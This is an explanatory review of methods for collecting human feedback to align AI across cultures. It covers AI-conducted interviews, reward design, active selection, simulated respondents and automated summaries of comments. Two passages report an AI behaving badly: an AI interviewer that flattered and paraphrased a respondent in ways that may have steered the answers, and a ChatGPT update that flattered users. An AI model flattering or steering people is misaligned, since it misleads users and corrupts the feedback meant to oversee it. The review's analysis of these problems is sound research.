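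Anthropic replies that if question order explained the link, it should be about equally strong for every subject, but it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the level expected by chance. This is a reasonable argument that order is not the whole explanation. Talkativeness could also explain the link, because someone who writes three times as much will mention more benefits and more harms. Anthropic could have tested the effect of order by asking a random half of the 80,508 people about their concerns first.

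Claude both conducted these interviews about AI and coded the answers. People may be more polite about AI when an AI is asking. If Claude also tends to read ambiguous remarks about AI favourably, its coding would add to the bias. Having another company's model and some human readers code a sample would reveal bias in the coding, but not in the answers.

In a later analysis, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic used Claude to infer people's occupations, career stages and productivity gains from passing remarks, since the interviewer had not asked about them. Claude could infer career stage for only about half of them, and 42% gave no clear sign of whether AI had made them more productive. Anthropic acknowledges that some inferences may be wrong and recommends checking the findings with direct questions.

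### What happens to the answers

Anthropic says that the interviews inform how it builds Claude. Its terms for the December interviews allow it to use the answers for research and to improve its models. For interviews since 23 March 2026, it may also combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude. Anthropic also says on its *Societal Impacts* page that the research team's findings lead to new evaluations, product improvements and changes in Claude's behaviour.

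The terms permit training Claude on the interviews, but none of these documents describes such training or names a change in Claude's behaviour that resulted from the interviews. Participants have an interest in knowing whether either happened, because the interviewer told them that Anthropic would use what it learned to build Claude.

The clearest documented result is another study, which Anthropic announced would look at whether Claude improves people's lives. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that wellbeing had more to do with how people approached AI than with how much they used Claude. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the researchers surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again six months later. Those 624 users' ratings of their own competence fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12. Because 72% of the original group were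 not in the second survey, it is hard to say whether the others' ratings also fell.

### Turning a dialogue into a reward model

Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, use a dialogue to build a separate reward model for each person. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), works in five steps:

1. The user names a value, such as respect. Software sorts a large pool of clips of an agent's behaviour into groups and shows the user a typical clip from each group.
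2. For each clip, the user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent is being respectful.
3. A language model guesses which features the user is relying on and suggests others to consider.
4. The user responds to the guess and the suggestions, and can judge the clips again.
5. The system finds a new clip that the model is unsure about and asks the user to explain that one too.

To choose the clip in step 5, the system calculates

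uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

where each p is the probability the model gives to that label. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.1. Asking about the first clip is likely to teach the model more.

The reward model is a language model that is given the whole dialogue and a text description of a new behaviour, and predicts whether this user would call the behaviour respectful. A developer can then train an agent on those predictions.

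*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports on the same system and the same 30 participants, all from the University of Waterloo in Canada. In the first study, 21 people judged whether an apple-picking agent was respecting its neighbours. Between them they used 12 features, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or picked up rubbish, and only two people used the same set. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone.

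The researchers compared IRDA with a language model that saw people's explanations of clips but not the reflective dialogue, and with conventional neural networks trained on 30 labels per person. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's other judgments. The apple-farm figures are the mean of the accuracy on respectful clips and the accuracy on disrespectful clips, so guessing would score 50%.

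| Method | Apple farm | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

On the apple farm, pooling everyone's labels did no better than guessing, because people disagreed about what respect meant. The personal dialogue worked best there. People agreed more about the car, and in that case both neural networks easily beat the dialogue.

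Blair and colleagues stress that IRDA needs only four to six clips per person, but the conversation about them took 16 minutes on average in the first study and 18 in the second. At the speed participants worked, labelling 30 scenarios would have taken 7 or 8 minutes. So the dialogue took at least twice as long as labelling, and in the second study it produced a less accurate model.

Another problem is that participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, when the system's suggestions had already changed several people's idea of respect. Someone who hadn't thought about rubbish until the system mentioned it might then have judged every clip by it. IRDA had a record of that suggestion and the comparison model did not, so part of IRDA's advantage may come from predicting preferences it had helped to create. Asking people to label half of the scenarios before the dialogue would show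 how far their judgments moved.

These results also come from older OpenAI models, and current ones would probably make better use of a dialogue. But a dialogue would still take time, and the system would still influence the user.

### Comparisons with human interviewers and written questions

In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with a human or an AI interviewer. The human interviewers were trained but not experts, and the AI was a small open model running on the researchers' own computers. Interviews took about as long either way, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65% more text in total. Answers to individual questions tended to be longer with a human.

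*AInterviewer* (2026), which seems to describe the same experiment, attributes the extra text to the AI writing each question much faster. Answers were slightly more specific with human interviewers (3.8 compared with 3.5), but that difference could easily be due to chance. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, so it doesn't show that AI and human interviewers are equally good. Most current models are also far more capable than the one the students talked to.

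Only students in the AI group skipped questions. They may have cared less about the interview, or felt freer to refuse. A refusal is more useful to a developer than an invented opinion. But if people in some cultures find it easier to refuse a machine, more answers will be missing from those cultures.

Some larger studies have no human interviewers, so they can't help a developer choose between AI and a human. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), 450 people each spoke to one of five AI interviewers about weight management, Asian American identity or AI at work. All five used the same underlying model, so the study can help a developer compare interview designs.

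Follow-up questions generally get longer answers with more reasons than a single written question does, but they take more time. It is less clear that they make people more candid. Anthropic's researchers were surprised by how open people were in the December interviews, and many commentators think this was because a machine doesn't judge. But a reader who has run large surveys inside products says, in a comment on *What do you want from AI?*, that plain open-ended questions also drew intensely personal answers.

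One participant's full transcript, published as *anthropic research subject #80,508*, fits the reader's account. The most personal passage, about a few days of mental distress after talking to a chatbot, came when the interviewer asked whether there was anything else to add, a question that could end any written survey. The interviewer had asked people at the start not to share health details. One transcript is weak evidence, but Anthropic could test this by giving some users the same questions with an empty text box.

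The biggest gap in this evidence is language. The students' interviews were all in English, so they can't show whether an AI interviewer asks equally good follow-ups in Amharic or Tamil. People who speak several languages may also switch between them mid-answer. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a report on two studies that used an AI interviewer, warns that such a system may handle this switching inconsistently, misunderstand answers or ask shallow follow-ups. If these problems are more common in some languages, speakers of those languages will seem to have less to say.

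### Steering the respondent

In the published transcript, the interviewer praised or paraphrased nearly every answer. When the participant compared working with AI to conducting an orchestra, the interviewer called it "a powerful image" and kept returning to it. The participant mentioned feeling in control of one tool, and the interviewer later described control as central to the participant's vision. A model that codes the whole transcript might count a concern about autonomy partly because of the interviewer's words.

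The interviewer may have understood the participant well, since the participant reread the conversation three months later and still wanted to be the conductor. But praise rewards a particular kind of answer, and a polite respondent may find it hard to reject a flattering summary. Researchers could instruct an AI interviewer to use the neutral prompts of think-aloud protocols, which avoid this problem. They could also code only the respondent's words, using the interviewer's questions as context.

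Chatbots used for persuasion can change people's opinions. One that only asks questions should have much less influence, but even a small effect would matter in a very large study. With 80,508 people, the margin of error from random sampling is about a third of a percentage point, so an interviewer that shifted the results by one percentage point would introduce an error three times as large. Human interviewers also influence answers, but their biases differ and partly cancel out, whereas a single model repeats the same bias in every interview. To measure the effect, researchers can randomly assign people to give their opinions either before or after the interview, then compare the two groups.

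### Data and meaning

Some qualitative researchers object to AI interviewing altogether. Penn State's *IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation* describes an essay by Kelley Cotter, Priya Kumar and Ankolika De, who argue that AI interviewers produce data but not meaning. Cotter says Anthropic seemed to misunderstand what qualitative research offers. The argument also appears in Social Science Space (2026), along with the question of whether a model with no lived experience or capacity for self-reflection can connect with people well enough to understand their worlds.

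A human interviewer who grew up near the market trader might notice that she never mentions her husband, or that "my English is slow" is an apology. Anthropic concedes that its text-only interviewer can't detect tone of voice or body language. It adds that its researchers plan the studies and help interpret the results, and that 1,250 interviews with human interviewers would have been expensive and slow. *AInterviewer* calls its results promising but says they don't show that AI can replace expert interviewers.

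How much the objection matters depends on what the developer needs to learn. To find out that many people in East Africa want replies in Swahili, a developer needs a lot of short conversations but little insight into each one. Understanding what someone means by a respectful reply requires more insight into each conversation. A developer could have local researchers conduct 20 or 30 interviews in each language, using the same plan as the AI, then check whether they hear reasons that are missing from the AI's transcripts.

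## Deciding whom to ask and what to ask next

Even 20 or 30 interviews per language add up, and most developers also want thousands of comparisons. With a fixed budget, they have to decide how many people to ask in each group and which questions are worth asking.

### Dividing a budget between groups

Survey statisticians have a standard rule for estimating a population's average as precisely as possible on a fixed budget:

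n_h ∝ N_h × σ_h / √c_h

For each group h, n_h is the number of people to ask, N_h is the group's size in the population, σ_h is the standard deviation of its members' answers, and c_h is the cost of asking one of them. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Groups therefore get more interviews if they are larger, if their members' answers vary more, or if their members are cheaper to reach. Cost appears as a square root because each extra interview in a group adds less precision than the one before, so the first few are worth paying for even in an expensive group.

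Suppose two groups are the same size and each is evenly split between two replies, but asking one person costs $10 in the first group and $40 in the second. The number of interviews in each group should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per person, so the second group gets half as many as the first. The table compares this division of a $6,000 budget with interviewing equal numbers from each group.

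| | People asked, first group | People asked, second group | Margin of error, everyone | Margin, first group | Margin, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rule | 200 | 100 | 6.0 points | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| Equal numbers | 120 | 120 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 8.9 points |

The rule gives the best overall estimate but a less precise one for the second group, only because its members cost more to reach. Sampling equal numbers from each group would make the overall estimate just 0.3 points worse, which seems a small loss if the agent has to serve both groups.

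The trade-off is worse when the expensive group is also small. If it makes up only 20% of the population, the rule gives the majority 400 interviews and the minority 50, so the minority's margin of error is about 14 points. Interviewing 100 minority members instead cuts this to about 10 points but leaves money for only 200 people from the majority. After weighting, the margin for the whole population grows from 4.8 to 5.9 points.

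Developers don't know σ_h in advance, though a small pilot can give a rough estimate. For a choice between two replies, σ_h is 0.3 if 90% of the group agree and 0.5 if the group is evenly split. A developer who assumes 90% agreement in an evenly split group will give it about 40% too few interviews relative to other groups. The rule also leaves out fixed costs. Translating a task and testing it with native speakers costs the same for 50 people as for 500, so the developer should subtract these costs for every language from the budget before dividing the rest among the groups.

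### Information gain

An answer is worth paying for if it changes what the developer believes. Information gain measures the expected reduction in uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the amount of information in a fair coin toss. For a choice between replies A and B, the formula is:

information gain = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

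Each prediction is the probability that the annotator chooses A if one hypothesis about them is true. H(p) is the uncertainty of a choice with probability p, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%. The first term is the developer's uncertainty about the answer now. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which hypothesis was true.

Suppose a developer thinks a new annotator is equally likely to want comfort from a chatbot or a practical plan. Here are three comparisons the developer could offer:

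| Comparison | Chance of A if they want comfort | Chance of A if they want a plan | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is kind but has no advice, B is blunt but has a detailed plan | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| A and B differ only in their greeting | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A is kind and has a plan, B is blunt and has none | 90% | 90% | 0 |

In the first comparison, the predictions average 50%, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the annotator picks A, the probability that they want comfort rises from 50% to 90%. The choice between greetings is equally hard to predict, but it reveals nothing because the prediction is the same under both hypotheses. The last comparison also reveals nothing, since A is the likely choice either way.

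Some selection methods are based only on how hard an answer is to predict. For example, the formula Blair and colleagues used to choose clips would give the first two comparisons the same top score.

### Savings from active selection

Active selection means choosing each new question by how much its answer should help training. Developers can't list every hypothesis about what people like, so they often train many versions of a reward model and ask people about the responses the versions disagree on.

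In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with 100 versions that shared most of their parameters. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote 16 responses, and the system asked about the pair on which the 100 predictions varied most. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, it picked the answers "positive" and "Neutral". The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

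With fewer than 20,000 choices, Asghari and colleagues' chatbot did as well as one trained conventionally on 200,000. They project that a million choices would be as effective as a billion collected conventionally, but this extrapolates far beyond their data. Selection also accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction, because the new method updated the chatbot after every 64 choices, while the conventional method collected all its choices on responses from the original chatbot.

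*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) compared active and random selection of pairs while updating the chatbot regularly in both cases, which isolates the effect of selection. It found little or no benefit from active selection, which made each round take about 20 times as long. The extra time would hardly matter if each human comparison cost a dollar or more, but active selection didn't reduce the number of comparisons needed. It did help with one small model, Gemma-2B. Training that model to be harmless with randomly selected pairs sometimes ruined its general abilities, and active selection prevented this.

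In a third, more encouraging experiment, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat standard methods with as little as a sixth of the labels. Its two new methods, which chose pairs of responses with a large predicted gap in quality, did better than a method that chose pairs only for their uncertainty. The results probably differ because Melikidze and colleagues chose from the responses of 30 models, while Oh and colleagues chose from those of one, and the choice of pair matters little when all the responses are much alike.

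All three experiments used labels from AI models, so none shows how many human judgments active selection would save. In the DeepMind experiment, a single reward model made every choice, so the simulated annotators differed only by chance, unlike annotators from different cultures.

### Questions that divide people

Active selection can skip the questions that divide people if the reward model assumes everyone has the same preferences. In the earlier example of an 80% majority and a 20% minority, 74% of all annotators choose the sympathetic reply. After enough answers, every version of a pooled reward model will predict 74%, so the information gain from asking again is zero.

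If the developer instead allows for two kinds of people and thinks a new annotator has an 80% chance of belonging to the majority, the same comparison yields 0.36 bits about which kind the annotator is. A developer using the pooled model would stop asking this question, even though it could have identified annotators in the minority.

Starting with unrepresentative data causes a related problem, which *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes for text classification. Researchers looking for a rare kind of text usually collect the first examples with a keyword search. A classifier trained on these examples may give low scores to other varieties of that text, so the selection method never picks them and later classifiers miss them too. For instance, if the first examples of religious hate speech target only some religions, the system may keep missing attacks on others.

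The same could happen with preferences. If a developer starts with comparisons from one country, all 100 versions of the reward model may make the same wrong predictions about a second country. Asking some randomly chosen questions in every group would help reveal such errors.

Setting each group's budget before choosing questions also keeps the software from skipping groups because they are expensive to ask. If it chose questions by information per dollar alone, it would ask someone who costs $40 only when the question was at least four times as informative as one to someone who costs $10.

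*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) tests active selection with fixed groups. It measures distortion, which is 1 when a group gets the best available outcome and rises as the outcome gets worse. For the worst-served group, active selection lowered distortion from 1.091 to 1.080 in a study of coffee ratings and from 1.099 to 1.070 in a study of text-completion ratings. These gains are small, and the active and passive methods also normalised scores differently. Taking groups into account, instead of learning for the population as a whole, helped more than active selection did.

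### Remote crowds for robots and simulated agents

People can judge a robot's progress over the internet. In 2023, Torne and colleagues introduced HuGE (Human-Guided Exploration), in which people look at two images and say which is closer to the goal. Their answers guide only where the robot explores next. The robot learns the movements from its own attempts, so wrong answers can slow it down but don't directly teach it the wrong behaviour. Experiments with real robot arms used feedback from 109 non-experts in 13 countries.

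Uni-RLHF, by Yuan and colleagues in the same year, built a platform for collecting several kinds of feedback on simulated agents and released crowd labels for more than 30 tasks. Neither project seems to have measured cultural differences. That omission may not matter much for HuGE, since people everywhere can probably agree on whether a block is nearer its target. It would matter more for behaviour with social meaning, such as how close a robot comes to a stranger or whom it serves first.

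*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly uses simulated annotators but also tests its methods on Yuan and colleagues' crowd labels. The paper suggests that these labels may combine several sets of preferences, which its algorithms would capture poorly because they assume a single annotator. It leaves feedback from several annotators to future work. Active selection was unreliable even with simulated annotators. In one analysis of 12 tasks, it did worse overall than random selection, mostly because of very poor results on two of them.

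No recent study seems to have trained a robot on feedback from several countries and compared what people in each country wanted. As an inexpensive first step, researchers could record each annotator's country and have people from every country judge some of the same clips.

### Feedback in ordinary use

Users give some feedback without being asked or paid. But *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about a million ChatGPT conversations and found feedback in only about 4% of them. Much of it was vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

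In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found much more feedback. They read 223 English conversations between people and chatbots, each with at least two user messages, and counted 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Their definition was broad, and in 61 of the 101 cases the user had repeated or rephrased a request or asked for clarification. Only nine cases were positive, perhaps because users gain more from correcting a chatbot than from thanking it.

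Finding this feedback automatically is difficult. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the same conversations, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 were real feedback, and missed 43 others. They argue that many of the mistakes were debatable. They then applied the method to a million conversations and trained three models on the positive examples. A human judge preferred the trained versions 69% to 82% of the time. But the original versions were text predictors not yet trained to chat, so almost any set of decent conversations might have helped.

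To find out why people give so little feedback, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users. They identified four barriers, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. These are based on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation try to be truthful, relevant, clear and suitably informative. Verifiability is a barrier, for example, when people can't tell whether an answer is wrong because they have no way to check it. In a second study, 20 people gave more frequent and better feedback with an interface designed to address these barriers than with ordinary ChatGPT. If language is part of the difficulty, people using a chatbot in their second language may be especially likely to give no feedback.

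Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed the feedback tools of 32 AI products in a project with the online marketplace eBay. The tools were often hard to find, used unclear terms and were designed with little attention to what users would gain from giving feedback. The researchers then designed their own tool and tested it with 13 eBay users, all in the US. The review covered only products available in English, so the findings may miss problems that other users face.

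Making the buttons easier to find could bring in more feedback, but that feedback might not be a good guide for training. Frik and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that a new reward signal, based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, contributed to a 2025 update making ChatGPT flatter its users too much.

Inferring people's preferences from their behaviour instead of asking them may give misleading results. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to talk to four models without knowing which was which. In 72% of cases, the model a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for. Guesses based on which model participants wrote to first, or how much they wrote to it, matched their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. People may write a lot to a model because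 they like it or because they keep having to correct it.

### Transfer between languages

Preference training in one language can improve a model's answers in others, which could reduce how much feedback each language needs. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained a model on generated preference data and extended the method to 23 languages, which cover about half of the world's population. They observed this transfer between languages and found that more data helped. Their model beat the previous best multilingual model of its size in 54.4% of comparisons.

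This is evidence that the general quality of answers can transfer, but it doesn't show that people's values transfer too. Speakers of every language probably welcome clear answers, but some may not welcome blunt advice. If annotators in one country teach a model to be blunt, and it becomes blunt in Korean too, it may still win most comparisons because its answers are more accurate.

A developer can check for this with a little local feedback. Before collecting a full dataset in Korean, the developer could ask Korean speakers for 300 comparisons and see how many the existing reward model predicts correctly. If it gets about 70% right, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points. The developer should also look separately at comparisons about manners and values, because good predictions on factual questions could hide poor predictions on those topics.

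### Simulated respondents

The cheapest substitute for a human respondent is a language model. The developer gives the model a persona, such as a description of someone's age, country and views, and asks it which reply that person would choose.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) compared simulated choices with real ones. About 100 people who knew the Chicago housing market each read ten pairs of descriptions of homes for sale and chose the better description in each pair. Given some of a person's choices and reasons, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, predicted that person's other choices with 61.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Yang concludes that this is too low for simulated choices to replace human judgments reliably. The model favored long descriptions more than the participants did, which was one identifiable cause of error.

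Even a perfect simulation of a person would not match their choices 100% of the time, because people don't always repeat their own choices. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues estimated the ceiling by checking how often the model a participant ranked first was also the one they had rated highest, which was 68.8% of the time. They then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's background, values and wishes for how an AI should behave. GPT-4o chose the same favourite as the participant 40.1% of the time when it read their actual conversations with the four models, and 32.3% when it held the conversations itself, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

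The errors largely cancelled out across participants, so the simulation ranked the four models in nearly the same order as people did. It may therefore be good enough to compare versions of a chatbot for a whole population. But when it held its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its list best 44.9% of the time and the last one only 7.2%. If a developer had always listed the models in the same order, the results would have mostly reflected the models' positions in the list.

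### Differences within groups

A simulation can get the average right and still badly misrepresent a population. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer the sympathetic reply. A model that simulates everyone in the first group as preferring it, and nobody in the second, gets the overall 50% right. But group membership explains all of the variation in the simulated choices, compared with only 4% in the real population.

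*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) points out that researchers often treat a simulated respondent as a random draw from the people who fit a persona. If this were accurate, the persona would predict simulated answers only about as well as it predicts real people's answers.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared the answers of four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with surveys of the US and of 63 countries. In the US, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The models exaggerated differences between groups by a factor of two to four. A company that used them to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong one in at least half of the cases.

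Chen and colleagues also compared the models with a simple lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same background. No model beat the best of their simple methods at predicting individuals, and on the 63-country survey every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Larger models didn't do better. These results apply to models that receive only a demographic description, and richer information might help.

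Other researchers have found the same loss of variety. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites studies in which simulated samples matched human averages but varied too little. In PRISM-X, simulated users' conversations were far more alike than real users' conversations, especially those about emotional wellbeing. The simulated users tended to raise general policy debates such as universal basic income, and only real people raised subjects such as abortion or Israel and Palestine. RLHF may be partly responsible, though *Answering the persona, not the person* notes that nobody has shown this to be the reason in the paper's own experiments.

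Simulations can also exaggerate disagreement. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared simulated and real choices in 78 design tasks. The simulated choices were usually spread more evenly across the options, and the most popular option in the simulation matched the real one in only 53% of tasks. A developer therefore can't fix simulated answers by adding a standard amount of variation.

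Asking a model what share of a group would choose each reply may be better than having it play the group's members one at a time. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites evidence that models are better at describing the spread of opinion in a group than at simulating it.

### Combining real and simulated answers

A simulation can also answer only the questions on which its confidence is high and leave the rest to people. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025), 88 US crowd workers answered questions about themselves and completed three surveys. GPT-4o then acted as each worker's "digital twin" on 43 new questions, leaving a question to the worker if its confidence was 75% or less. It answered about half of them, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. Its guesses on the rest would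 have been off by about 1.5 points.

Using a model's confident predictions in place of workers' answers could save workers time on repetitive questions. But a model may be most confident when nearly everyone with a similar background gives the same answer, so it could be confidently wrong about someone with unusual views. The developer would then lose the answers that a diverse sample is meant to provide.

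Another approach is to simulate many people's answers to a question, ask a smaller number of real people the same question, and use the difference between their real and simulated answers to correct the simulated average. This removes the simulation's average bias, but it saves money only if the simulation predicts individuals well. If a question splits people evenly and the simulation is right 61.6% of the time, the correlation between simulated and real answers is about 0.23. The developer then needs only about 5% fewer real people for the same precision, even with unlimited free simulations. If the simulation were right 90% of the time, the developer would need 64% fewer.

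The developer can count on these savings only for the population on which it has tested the simulation. A model may predict Americans' answers well but Kenyans' answers poorly, and the developer can check this only by collecting real answers from Kenyans. The savings are therefore hardest to establish for the groups that are most expensive to reach.

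## What automated summaries of feedback leave out

Reading 10,000 comments at one minute each would take one person about 167 hours, so most developers who collect comments from thousands of real people will have a language model summarize them. This automated summary may be a short text or a set of counts, and it may be the only version of the feedback that anyone at the company reads.

### Three ways to condense comments

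The simplest method is to put every comment into one long prompt and ask a model for a summary. Because the model has all the comments at once, it can pick up a complaint that recurs in several languages. But if the summary doesn't mention a view, the reader can't tell whether nobody expressed it or the model left it out.

When the comments don't fit into one prompt, the developer can split them into batches, have the model summarise each one, and then merge the summaries, but a view can be lost in either the summarising or the merging.

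The third method is to have the model label each comment, then count the labels. This loses whatever the labels don't cover. Allowing only one label per comment loses even more, as it did when Anthropic recorded a single main hope for each person it interviewed.

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early pilot that used Anthropic's Claude to summarise discussions from Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The pilot tested both batches and a single long prompt. Its main example was a 2018 discussion among about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. Human analysts typically spend dozens of hours on a Polis report.

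At first, Claude could only take in about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so the researchers summarized the comments in batches and merged the summaries. One result described a group of residents as mostly disagreeing with comments about the opioid crisis, but left out which side of the issue they were on. Anthropic then released a version that could take in the whole discussion. Its summary was much more specific. For example, it described one group as supporting LGBTQ rights and a higher minimum wage, and the other as opposing both. The longer prompt probably helped, but the model had also changed, and the earlier summary covered only a small set of comments. Current models accept far longer prompts, but a collection the size of Anthropic's 80,508 interviews still has to be split up.

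### Rare views in batches

Suppose a developer divides 1,000 comments at random into 20 batches of 50, and the model keeps only themes that come up at least three times in a batch. If 2% of people hold a view, the average batch contains one comment expressing it. The chance that a batch contains three or more is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹ − 1,225 × 0.02² × 0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.08

The subtracted terms are the chances of no mentions, one mention and two mentions (a batch of 50 contains 1,225 possible pairs of comments).

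| Share of people with the view | Average mentions per batch | Chance of surviving in a batch | Average number of batches where it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 8% | 1.6 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 46% | 9.2 |
| 10% | 5 | 89% | 17.8 |
| 20% | 10 | over 99% | 20 |

About 20 people in the sample hold the 2% view, but there is roughly a 20% chance that it is dropped from every batch. If the merging step also drops themes that appear in fewer than three batches, the view has only about a 20% chance of reaching the final summary.

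Models don't usually apply an exact cut-off, but an instruction to list the main themes can have a similar effect. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US regulations, found that the provisions people commented on received a median of two comments each. A cut-off of three comments would therefore exclude at least half of those provisions, even if nobody split the comments into batches.

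The developer can avoid much of the loss by having the model keep every theme with its count and applying any cut-off only after the batches are merged. The 2% view, with about 20 mentions in total, would then easily pass a threshold of three. The merging step still has to match "too wordy" in one batch with "endless introductions" in another, because they are the same complaint.

Sorting comments by language instead of shuffling them may also help. If all 20 people wrote in Swahili, and the Swahili comments fill two batches, each of those batches will contain about ten mentions.

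### Coding errors that look like cultural differences

A model that codes comments can miss a view or see it where it isn't. Sensitivity is the share of comments expressing the view that the model labels correctly. Specificity is the share of all other comments that it correctly leaves unlabelled. If p is the true share of comments that express the view, the share in the coded data will be:

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

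Suppose 5% of people in each of two language groups complain that a chatbot is disrespectful. The model that detects these complaints has a specificity of 97% in both languages, but its sensitivity is 80% in one and 60% in the other.

| | Higher-sensitivity language | Lower-sensitivity language |
|---|---|---|
| True share of complaints | 5% | 5% |
| Complaints the model labels | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Other comments it labels by mistake | 2.85% | 2.85% |
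| Observed share | 6.9% | 5.9% |

The coded data show a difference of one percentage point between the two languages, but the true rates are the same. With 10,000 comments in each language, this false difference would be statistically significant. Both figures are also too high, and in the language where the coding has lower sensitivity, nearly half of the comments labelled as complaints about disrespect are mislabelled.

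False positives are a particular problem for rare views because so many comments that don't express the view could be mislabeled. If specificity fell from 97% to 96% in one language, the view's observed share in that language would rise by 0.95 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the effect of the 20-point gap in sensitivity.

The developer can correct the figures by rearranging the formula:

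p = (observed share − (1 − specificity))/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 5% for both languages, but only if the developer knows the model's sensitivity and specificity in each. Native speakers would have to label about 1,000 comments per language to find 50 real complaints, and the sensitivity estimate would still have a margin of error of 11 to 14 points.

Models can also agree on whether a comment supports a proposal but differ in how they label its main argument. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models code 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. All four distinguished support from opposition with average accuracies of 93% to 96%. But when the models also named each comment's main argument in a word or two, one produced an average of 137 different themes and another produced 237. Some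 of the extra themes are probably the same idea in other words, such as "cost" and "expense".

The models' deepest disagreements disappeared when they had to choose from 17 categories that experts had written for the same comments. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hid these disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that makes two arguments still gets only one label. Some of the agreement may be real, though, if the categories were clearer than the open question.

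In a final test, a human annotator labelled 40 comments, looked at the models' labels, and could then revise their own. The revisions often added an idea that none of the models had produced. This was one person's reading of a few comments, but it suggests that adding more models doesn't fully replace a human reader.

### True sentences, misleading summaries

A common way to check a summary is to look for comments that support each sentence. This catches invented claims but misses omissions, because the person checking never looks at comments the summary left out.

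Suppose 1,000 annotators compare two chatbot replies to a panicking presenter, and 800 say they prefer the sympathetic one while 200 say they prefer the blunt one. "People appreciated the chatbot's sympathy" is true, but it leaves out the 200. "Some people liked sympathy, while others preferred directness" includes them, but a reader could take it to mean an even split. "People care about a chatbot's tone" covers all 1,000 but omits that they want opposite tones. A summary made up of such sentences could be accurate and still lead the developer to train the wrong chatbot.

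### DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced a dataset called DeliberationBank to measure how well summaries represent people. It contains responses to ten questions, each answered by 300 people in the US. Half of the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and the rest were open-ended, such as how AI had changed the person's life.

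Five models wrote 750 summaries of samples of these 3,000 answers. Another 4,500 people then each wrote an answer to one question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary. The models hadn't seen these people's answers, so the ratings show how well a summary covers views in the wider population, including any that nobody in the sample expressed.

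The researchers trained a small model to predict the ratings so that they could score many more summaries. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried. They used it to score summaries by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5-mini, or about 3.4 to 4.0 on the five-point scale.

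Scores rose as the number of answers being summarized increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The paper concludes that models make poor use of larger inputs. Scores may also have levelled off because the first 100 people had already raised most of the common points.

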